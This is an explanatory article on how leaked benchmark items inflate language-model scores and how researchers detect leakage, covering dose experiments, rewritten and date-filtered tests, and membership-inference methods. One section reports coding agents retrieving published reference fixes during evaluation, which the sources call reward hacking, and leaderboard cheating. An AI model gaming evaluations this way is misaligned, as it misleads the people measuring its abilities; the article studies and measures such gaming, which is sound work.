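The claim assumes that the curve keeps its shape indefinitely. The team fitted it to models of five sizes, which span a factor of only about 100 in computation, and trained one model for each combination of size and dose. The fitted floor, a loss of 3.594, is equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens at every step. A model trained on clean text could very likely predict mathematical solutions better than that, so the floor is probably too high. The experiment does support the weaker claim that one copy of the test can measurably improve a model's predictions of it. This improvement can appear in the loss long before it appears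 in scores, because a model may assign every correct token a slightly higher probability and still never produce a complete correct solution.

### Why the same leak can matter a lot or hardly at all

In an earlier study, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into pre-training data. They repeated separate groups of items between 4 and 144 times and left out 10,000 items for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for efficient training named after the Chinchilla model.

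| Parameters | Items left out | 4 repetitions | 12 repetitions | 144 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four repetitions added 11 points for Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model was almost the same size and trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, yet ten copies raised its score only a little. The type of test probably explains much of the difference. Bordt and colleagues scored answer options by the probability the model gave them, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, which required the model to write out a whole solution. The jump in score near 100 copies is therefore not a general threshold for leakage.

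Developers now usually train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, and the effect of leakage shrank when Bordt and colleagues also used more text. Repeating test items 12 times raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but gave no measurable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the team inserted all the test items early and then trained only on clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model did no better on items it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. The clean text had to be new for the advantage to disappear, since some of it remained when the team kept repeating the same 100 million tokens.

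The team also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Leakage thus looks potent in some experiments and negligible in others. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), a paper by Schaeffer and several of the same co-authors, attributes this to two factors. A model memorises a test if it has the capacity, meaning enough parameters, and the incentive, meaning that memorising the test lowers its training loss by enough. The incentive depends on the dose:

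dose = number of copies × tokens per copy ÷ total training tokens

Llama 3 reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which 100 copies of MATH would make up about 0.001%. That share is some 2,000 times smaller than in the model with 344 million parameters. But the largest Llama 3 model has more than 1,000 times as many parameters, and greater capacity increases the effect, so the share alone is not enough to predict the gain.

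Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of dilution in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned test items and other texts to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. The same number of repetitions led to less memorisation in the larger corpus, as the dose explanation predicts. Six further models, trained with the inserted texts at different stages, could forget texts that did not keep appearing.

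A long training run does not always erase the effect of a heavy leak. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the multiple-choice experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Repeating test items four times raised the score by only about one point, but repeating them 144 times still raised it by 19. Timing also mattered in the earlier study by Bordt and colleagues, where test items had the least effect when the model saw them mostly at the start of training and the most when they were spread evenly throughout.

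Test items leaked into post-training data can have a large effect because they come late in training and the datasets are small. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. The benchmarks made up 27% of the second dataset, a far larger share than an accidental leak in a web crawl could reach.

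### LeakScale: a control for every task

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), published in September, gives every task its own control. Each task involves a short Python or SQL program with one missing value, such as a threshold. The model is given the task, an arbitrary identifier called a key, and four possible values. A private registry links each key to one value. Nothing in the task reveals which value is right, so a model that has not seen the registry entry can only guess, with a 25% chance of success.

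Singh made 2,048 families of such tasks and tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each combination of model and programming language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. He trained one on the registry entries for half the families and the other on the entries for the rest. The effect for each family is the accuracy with the adapter trained on its entry minus the accuracy with the other adapter. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the effect because he tested both adapters on the same task with the same four values.

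Each family has an original version, a reworded version, and a version with new names for the tables, columns or data fields. Training used only the original version and a plain question that gave the key and asked for its value. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Model and language | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
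| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are statistically significant, but they are small given that each entry appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. If a model either has learned an entry or guesses, the share it has learned is the gain divided by 0.75, which is between 4% and 14% for the original tasks. Singh scaled the adapters down to between 28% and 44% of full strength, and stronger adapters might have produced different gains. He trained each adapter only once, so the results do not show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

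### Why some leaks survive rewording

LeakScale's gains persisted when the tasks were reworded, whereas those in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment disappeared. One likely reason is that all three versions of a LeakScale task contain the same key and have the same correct value, so rewording doesn't change the clue that the model memorised. In the SQL tasks, the correct value is also an arbitrary string unique to its family, so a model might favour it simply because it had learned to write that string.

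LeakScale shows that a memorised link between a code and an answer still works when the text around it changes. A real benchmark could leak in this way if its items contain distinctive names or numbers. The experiment does not show that a model can recognise a question from its meaning. Singh could not test this by removing the key, because 32 families share each program structure and only the key ties a family to its value.

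The key cannot be the whole explanation, because gains also survive rewording in ordinary test questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, including 100 GSM8K problems in their public wording. They tested the models on those problems, on 100 others that they had left out, and on paraphrases of both that kept the numbers and answers. Fine-tuning can change a model's general accuracy, so they calculated a difference in differences:

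effect = change in accuracy on leaked problems − change in accuracy on problems left out

The table gives this effect in percentage points, averaged over four training runs per model.

| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. Comparing scores on the original and paraphrased problems would therefore have shown a gap of only six points and missed most of the leak. The figures for OLMo-2-1B are hard to interpret because its accuracy on the left-out problems fell by 34 points in one run. Much of its apparent gain came from avoiding that drop on the leaked problems.

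Opoku and Banahene then leaked ARC questions into StableLM. In their first attempt, the training examples gave the answer as a letter, but the grader ranked the options by the probability of their text, and accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they leaked the text of the correct option instead, accuracy rose by 49 points. Whether a leak raises a score can thus depend on whether the leaked answers are in the format the grader scores.

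The ARC gain was just as large, at 51 points, when the team reworded the questions but kept the same options. It fell to about 20 points when they reworded the options too. The model had evidently memorised the text of the answers, but some of what it memorised carried over to new wording.

These results conflict with the collapse on MATH only for reworded problems. A model that memorised answers should fail when the numbers change, because the memorised answer is then wrong. But the reworded MATH problems kept their numbers and answers, as the GSM8K paraphrases did, and the outcomes were opposite.

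One plausible explanation is that the models differed. Opoku and Banahene started from trained assistants that already understood ordinary language and could solve some of the problems. Such a model may treat two wordings of a problem as nearly the same input. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were smaller and learned the test as a few long strings among web pages, so changing the opening of a string may have kept them from reproducing the rest. The studies also differed in training stage and solution length, and none of them varied one factor at a time. Leaking the same problems at the same dose into models of increasing ability, then testing each on paraphrases, would show whether ability explains the difference.

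### Estimating the effect in commercial models

Nobody can apply these results directly to a commercial model without knowing how many copies of a test it saw, in what form, and when. The experiments are also much smaller than commercial training runs. The largest model in this section that researchers trained from scratch with inserted test items has 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B was trained only through adapters. Most doses were far higher than an accidental leak would produce.

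Bordt and colleagues attempted an estimate for large models without training any. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. After many steps, the remaining share of an early update is

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ the size of each step. In their small models, the advantage from leaked items faded faster than this share did. If the same holds at scale, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. The Llama figure also assumes a typical value for λ.

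The estimate is of limited reassurance about public benchmarks. Developers usually shuffle their web data, so copies of a popular test are likely to appear throughout pre-training, not only in its first tenth. Even if a model completely forgot the early copies, the later ones would remain, along with any that enter in post-training.

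## Retesting models on new, altered or sealed-off versions of a test

Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data can still change the test. They can write new items that resemble the old ones, alter the old items so that the correct answers change, or close the routes by which an agent could look up an answer. If a model scores lower on an equally hard version that it cannot have seen, the difference is a candidate measure of leakage or overfitting. The trouble lies in "equally hard", because a drop in score has three parts:

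drop = advantage on the familiar version + extra difficulty of the new version + chance

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test and 72% on a new version. If the two versions are equally hard, familiarity with the original accounts for about eight points of the drop. If the new items are hard enough to lower any model's score by five points, familiarity accounts for only three. An evaluator can estimate this extra difficulty by testing a model that has seen neither version, then subtract that model's drop from the suspect model's. This works best when the two models are about equally able, because a model that solves almost nothing has almost no points to lose on harder items.

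A small drop doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test items, either. A model that could solve 95% of them without having seen them can gain at most five points from the leak. And if training on leaked items also helps with similar new ones, as it did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, the model keeps that part of the gain on the retest, which makes the drop smaller.

### GSM1k, a matched rewrite of GSM8K

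The best-known retest of this kind uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. To match GSM8K's difficulty, they showed each human annotator three of its problems that took a certain number of steps and asked for a new one that took the same number of steps. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded about a third because the new answer differed from the original. After a final review, the team removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models do worse with big numbers.

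The team then checked the match in three ways:

- People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on data older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

None of these checks is strong by itself. With only 14 solvers, a difference of a tenth in either direction could be missed by chance, and the old models solve so few problems that a harder set would barely lower their scores. But the results of the checks are consistent, and Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so the new set is unlikely to be much harder.

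The largest drops were about eight points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy across almost all sizes and releases, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing. For a model that scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points between two tests of this length, so a small drop in one model means little unless it recurs throughout the model's family.

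Tuning to the prompt template probably did not cause these gaps, because the team used the same template and answer extractor for both tests. Memorization is a more plausible cause, since models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger gaps. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

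The leading models' scores may not have dropped because their developers removed test items from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the lack of a gap reflects the models' ability, and we can infer very little from it about their training data.

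### MaxxBench, an altered version of a coding test

Tests for coding agents have the same problem, with much larger tasks. DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 programming tasks set in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the task writers started from scratch and never submitted their solutions to the projects. Shi (2026) of Datacurve said in a talk on the benchmark that the aim was to leave agents no published solution to retrieve. However, a public benchmark's own files can end up in training data, and Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page on a public hub lets anyone run the tasks.

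In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench. They took 89 DeepSWE tasks, altered either the instructions or the code that the agent starts from, and revised the hidden tests and reference solutions to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that they found such small changes sharply lowered the scores of many agents. It also repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

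Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. A rough calculation that treats all attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about eight points either way on each drop, so chance is unlikely to explain both. The replication also ran both versions in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, carries out its commands and sets its limits. Changing the harness can move a score as much as leakage can. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that the DeepSWE scores in four companies' launch announcements, from 67.4% to 75.4%, came from partly different setups. Subtracting a MaxxBench score from one of those would therefore mix the effect of leakage with the effect of the setup.

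Harder tasks remain a serious alternative explanation to leakage, because an added requirement gives the agent one more way to fail. If DeepSeek's agent completed the original parts of the tasks as often as before but missed the new requirement in 18% of the runs that would otherwise have passed, its score would fall from 75.8% to about 62% without any leakage. The equivalent miss rate for Kimi is 19%. Both rates are plausible for an unusual instruction in a long task.

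The simplest way to test this explanation is to run models released before May 2026 on both versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the agents in Datacurve's launch results, so they cannot have trained on the published benchmark. If they also lose about 14 points, the altered tasks are harder and the drop is weak evidence of leakage. If they lose only two or three points, most of the drop in the newer models needs another explanation.

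Reading the failed attempts would also help. An agent that remembers the original task should tend to deliver what the old version required, such as the old filenames, while an agent that merely finds the new task harder should fail in more varied ways. This evidence is weaker, because any programmer might follow the old requirement by default. Comparing the code changes that the two versions require could reveal an obvious mismatch. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) profiles 2,487 tasks from several coding benchmarks this way, but stresses that the profile cannot show why gains on one benchmark fail to carry over to another.

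The cleanest design has to start before the test is published. The test's writers would produce two versions of every task, publish one at random and keep the other private. Random choice makes the two sets equally hard on average, so if a model later scored lower on the private set, the gap could only come from familiarity with the published set or from chance.

Until someone runs such a check, MaxxBench shows only that these agents do worse on tasks slightly different from those in DeepSWE. It is reasonable to suspect leakage, particularly for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which can recall hidden test rules from another benchmark, but the drop alone does not prove it.

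### Items older and newer than the model

Instead of writing new items, evaluators can select existing ones by date. If an item first appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have trained on it. LiveCodeBench made this approach popular in 2024 with programming-contest problems, each labelled with its publication date. A sharp drop in a model's score on problems published after that cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the older ones.

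Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding agents in *SWE-rebench*. As in SWE-bench, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem. They compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April, and compared the newer tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench, which had been public since late 2023. Every model used the same prompts and harness and attempted each task five times. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved for six of the 13 configurations.

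| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | January tasks | March–April tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | not reported | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new version) | March 2025 | 39.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (old version) | December 2024 | 35.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

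GPT-4.1 was the only model whose score fell notably between the two periods, dropping 4.4 points. Four models released in 2024, including one not in the table, could not have trained on either set. Their scores rose by almost two points on average, so the later tasks do not seem to have been harder. GPT-4.1 did about six points worse than that trend.

Even so, this is weak evidence of leakage. The published percentages are consistent with about 117 tasks from January and 105 from March and April, and with so few tasks, chance in which ones were selected can easily move a score by five points. GPT-4.1 also came out in mid-April, so many of the later tasks were public before its release. Items published after a model's release are safely outside its training data, but items published before it may also be too recent to have been included. Many developers do not disclose when their training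 data ends.

All seven models in the other comparison scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the March–April tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that leakage may have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the tasks also differ in quality. Human reviewers removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench relies on a language model trained to imitate their judgements. In a check on 413 examples, the model's labels matched the reviewers' 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% of the time on whether the task was clear. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score.

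Comparing two models on the same pair of tests removes part of this problem. The new version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the old one by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.6 on the January tasks, but trailed it by 0.6 on the March–April tasks. The new version might have become more familiar with SWE-bench without getting better at fixing bugs. But since it led on the January tasks, the later reversal may be due to chance in which tasks fell into that period.

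### Answers looked up during the test

A recent task can still have a public solution by the time of the test, and an agent may then look up the reference fix, which is the change the project's own programmers made. The coding-tool company Cursor examined this in 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark made from past changes to public projects. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A second agent read the full record of each attempt, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the first agent had retrieved the known answer.

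Opus had found an existing fix in 63% of the successful attempts. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project history that came with the task in 9%.

To measure the effect on scores, Cursor reran the benchmark with the project history removed until grading and the internet blocked except for approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

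The 63% is therefore a poor measure of how much looking up fixes inflated the score. If the audited attempts passed at the reported rate of 87.1%, Opus solved about 55% of all the tasks with a retrieved fix. The restrictions lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. An agent may look up an answer it could have worked out itself because that is quicker.

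Losing internet access could also have hurt agents that used it legitimately, for example to read documentation. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions did little such harm, although a newer model may use the web more. Cursor had not yet adopted a SWE-bench fix that removes later changes from the project histories, so some of what it measured may no longer occur elsewhere. Look-up also depends on the prompt and became more frequent when Cursor told the agents to keep working without stopping.

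Cursor found smaller drops on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3 | 76.1 |

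Opus 4.8 seems to have improved on Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with open access, but by six with restricted access. Raising Opus 4.8's effort setting from high to maximum appears to add eight points with open access, but adds less than three with restricted access. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 configurations Cursor listed when access was restricted.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent that competes with others, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's own Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result unfavourable to the company. The score changes are also more reliable than the 63%, because they do not depend on the auditing agent's judgement. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve also reported agents that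 passed existing benchmarks by finding the answers, but Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark at the time.

Some leaderboards now penalise agents for looking up solutions. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, announced new rules for its 2.0 leaderboard after the community found several cases of cheating and look-up. Submitters must supply a full record of every passing attempt. A judging agent reads these records, and any attempt that relied on a solution from the internet scores zero. Submitters can challenge the verdict, and the organisers promised to publish the judge so that anyone can check results before submitting. The organisers take down the whole submission if the submitters themselves alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks.

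Scoring retrieved answers as zero discourages look-up, but it can greatly understate what an agent can do. By Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro if retrieved fixes had earned no credit, compared with the 73% it reached when it couldn't retrieve them. The method also relies on the judge to recognise every retrieved answer, and it doesn't address solutions that a model memorised in training.

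### Benchmarks that keep changing

Evaluators could keep replacing test items if fresh ones give a more trustworthy score. Fixed coding benchmarks already lose their usefulness quickly. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

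Writing new test items by hand takes a lot of work. The GSM1k team commissioned 2,108 short arithmetic problems and kept 1,205, and a DeepSWE task takes far more work than one of those problems. SWE-rebench automates much of this work. Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports and similar requests. Simple filters, such as requiring that the change include tests, left 153,400. A language model then generated installation instructions for each project, and the software checked that the tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, and the team chose 294 of them for the benchmark. The installation step worked for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, so the remaining tasks come disproportionately from software that is easy to install.

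Each renewal also means testing the models again. VentureBeat reported that an attempt at a DeepSWE task with GPT-5.4 cost $3.30, so four attempts at all 113 tasks would cost about $1,500. That is modest for one model, but a leaderboard's operators have to pay it for every model they want to keep, and they may be unable to retest old models that companies have withdrawn.

New items may also differ in difficulty, sometimes on purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 of a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. In the new version, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the grading is stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, set out to make the test harder, so neither drop is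 evidence of leakage. SWE-2's larger drop could mean that it had overfitted to the old version or that it performs less well on big tasks. The harder test also separates the models better. The six compared were within eight points of one another on version 1.1 and span almost 22 on version 2.0.

Even a small revision can make scores from different versions of a test impossible to compare. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, gives no comparison between its versions 1.0 and 1.1. The revision changed the task descriptions, the programs that check the results, the computing platform, the harness for two models and the effort settings for two others. A renewed benchmark can still rank models fairly on a given date if they all face the same items under the same conditions. To track progress over a year, its operators have to run some models on both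 the old and the new items and estimate how much the difficulty has shifted.

New items can also closely resemble old ones. One easy way to renew a test is to write each problem as a small program that generates new numbers every time, so that no exact item appears twice. Zhang, Da and colleagues object that this yields variations on the same problems and covers only a tiny part of the possible questions. Their own annotators worked from GSM8K examples, so a model that had practised thousands of similar word problems would be well prepared for GSM1k too.

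Badertdinov and colleagues published SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks for training coding agents, and the same software produces the fresh tasks for the benchmark. A developer can train on the published tasks and then do better on next month's without having seen any of them. Checking publication dates cannot detect this advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' approach of giving every model the same practice before the test would address it more directly, but few outsiders can apply it to commercial agents.

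## Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a test set

Outsiders can also leave a test unchanged and look for traces of it in the model, either by measuring the probability the model assigns to the text of the items or by prompting it to complete them. Researchers call this membership inference because it tries to infer whether a text was a member of the training set. It does not measure how much a leak raised a score, since, as Singh points out, a model may have trained on an item without any change in its answers.

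The detection rate of such a test is the share of seen texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen texts that it flags. A test that flags every text detects 100% of the seen texts, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

### The order of the items

A benchmark's public file lists its items in a particular order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned the order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test.

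The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then does the same for many random orders. The p-value is:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the published order is one of 100 orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. The p-value is the published order's rank divided by 100, so it is 0.01 if the published order comes first and 0.05 if four shuffles rank above it. A tester who flags every model with a p-value of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag about 5% of clean models.

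Because 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01, stronger evidence takes far more computation. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into groups of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each group. For each group they calculate s, the log-probability of the published order minus the average for the shuffled orders, and then test whether s is above zero on average:

t = average of s × √(number of groups) ÷ standard deviation of s

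Suppose that s averages 2 over 50 groups, with a standard deviation of 5. Then t is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003, even though some shuffles may have scored higher than the published order in many of the groups.

To check the detection rate, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled test sets, most of about 1,000 items. Both versions of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at around four.

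The test is weaker on a small file because fewer items follow one another, which leaves less evidence. It can also miss a heavy leak if the developer splits the file into separate training examples and shuffles them, as is common in post-training, because the model then never sees the published order. Rewording the items or storing them in another order can hide a leak in much the same way.

The false-positive rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. A file may group items by topic, number them or place near-duplicates side by side, and a model that never saw the file may still assign that order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues ran the test on MMLU's 57 subject files with two models that could not have trained on them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical research text. The test flagged at least one of the models on 14 files, while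 chance would explain only five or six at a threshold of 0.05.

The test gave no false positives for BioMedLM on seven other benchmarks. Oren and colleagues then tested four general models on the same seven and found one low p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC. If all four models were clean, the chance of at least one p-value that low in 28 tests would be about 3%, and they advise caution with a result so close to the threshold for significance. For the other combinations, they consider it unlikely that the models had seen the files more than two to ten times. The models could still have seen reworded copies or copies in a different order.

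### Text that is too easy to predict

Other methods examine one text at a time. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called Min-K% Prob. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, and training on the text should raise them. The method therefore averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues set k to 20.

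If the statement that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day has ten tokens, the score depends on the two with the lowest probabilities. A model that has never seen the statement might give "ducks" a probability of 0.005 and "16" a probability of 0.02. The average of their natural logarithms is −4.6. A model that has trained on the problem might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, for an average of −2.0. With a threshold of −3, the tester would flag only the second model.

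Text that is easy to predict produces the same signal as text seen in training. If an item uses only common words in a standard phrase, even its least probable tokens may be quite probable. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag such texts even when they are unseen. Benchmark questions often follow a formula, such as "How much does she make per day?", so they can score high even if the benchmark has not leaked. Quotations from well-known texts can also score high without a leak.

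Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia articles, 394 from before 2017 that the models had probably seen and 394 about events after 2022 that they could not have seen. They reported the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the average log-probability of the whole text. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier.

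An AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it does not state a false-positive rate. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. For a false-positive rate of 5%:

detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.72 would then mean that the detector catches about 21% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

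Those results probably overstate how well detection works. The unseen articles were years newer than the seen ones and named events and people that no earlier text had mentioned, so a detector could tell the two sets apart without any evidence of memorisation. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested five methods on seen and unseen texts from the same sources, and for most methods and kinds of text the results were close to guessing. It attributes the better earlier results largely to the difference in dates.

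### Completing a question from its first half

A completion probe doesn't require probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that return only text. The tester gives the model the first part of a test item and compares its continuation with the true ending. For example, one item begins by saying that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs and that she eats three. A model that has not seen the item might continue with a question about how many are left. If the model instead writes that she bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, it has probably seen the item, because it is unlikely to have guessed both numbers.

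Requiring an exact match can miss a model that remembers an item but changes a word or two. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) relaxes this requirement by sampling several continuations and measuring how many short word sequences they share with the true ending. This method did better than other methods that use only a model's text, and often about as well as methods that need its probabilities, but it was less effective on newer models such as GPT-4o.

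The length of the opening shown to the model affects both error rates. With a longer opening, a model that has seen the item is more likely to reproduce the rest, but a clean model is also more likely to guess it. Predictable endings are a particular problem at temperature 0. If each correct token in a 20-token ending has a probability of 0.9, a clean model will write the whole ending perfectly every time at temperature 0 and 12% of the time at temperature 1 (0.9²⁰).

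*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of false positives and false negatives in completion tests, cites a 2025 paper by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues on models that complete texts verbatim without explicit training on them. Such completions can cause false positives, so new items of the same style are a useful control. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none of the newer problems that served as a control.

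### The missing comparison

A control of this kind makes leakage more plausible, but it does not give a false-positive rate for the item being tested. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines that rate as the chance that the test would flag the model if its developer had trained it in the same way without the item. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the item. Outsiders do not have the training data or the exact method, and would seldom have the computing power.

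Most testers estimate the false positive rate on other texts that the model has not seen, but that rate can differ from the rate for the suspect item. Suppose a test flags any item that a model predicts well. If half of all training runs without the suspect item would by chance produce a model that predicts it well, the false positive rate for that item is 50%. A tester who measures the rate on newer items, which every such model predicts poorly, will get 0%.

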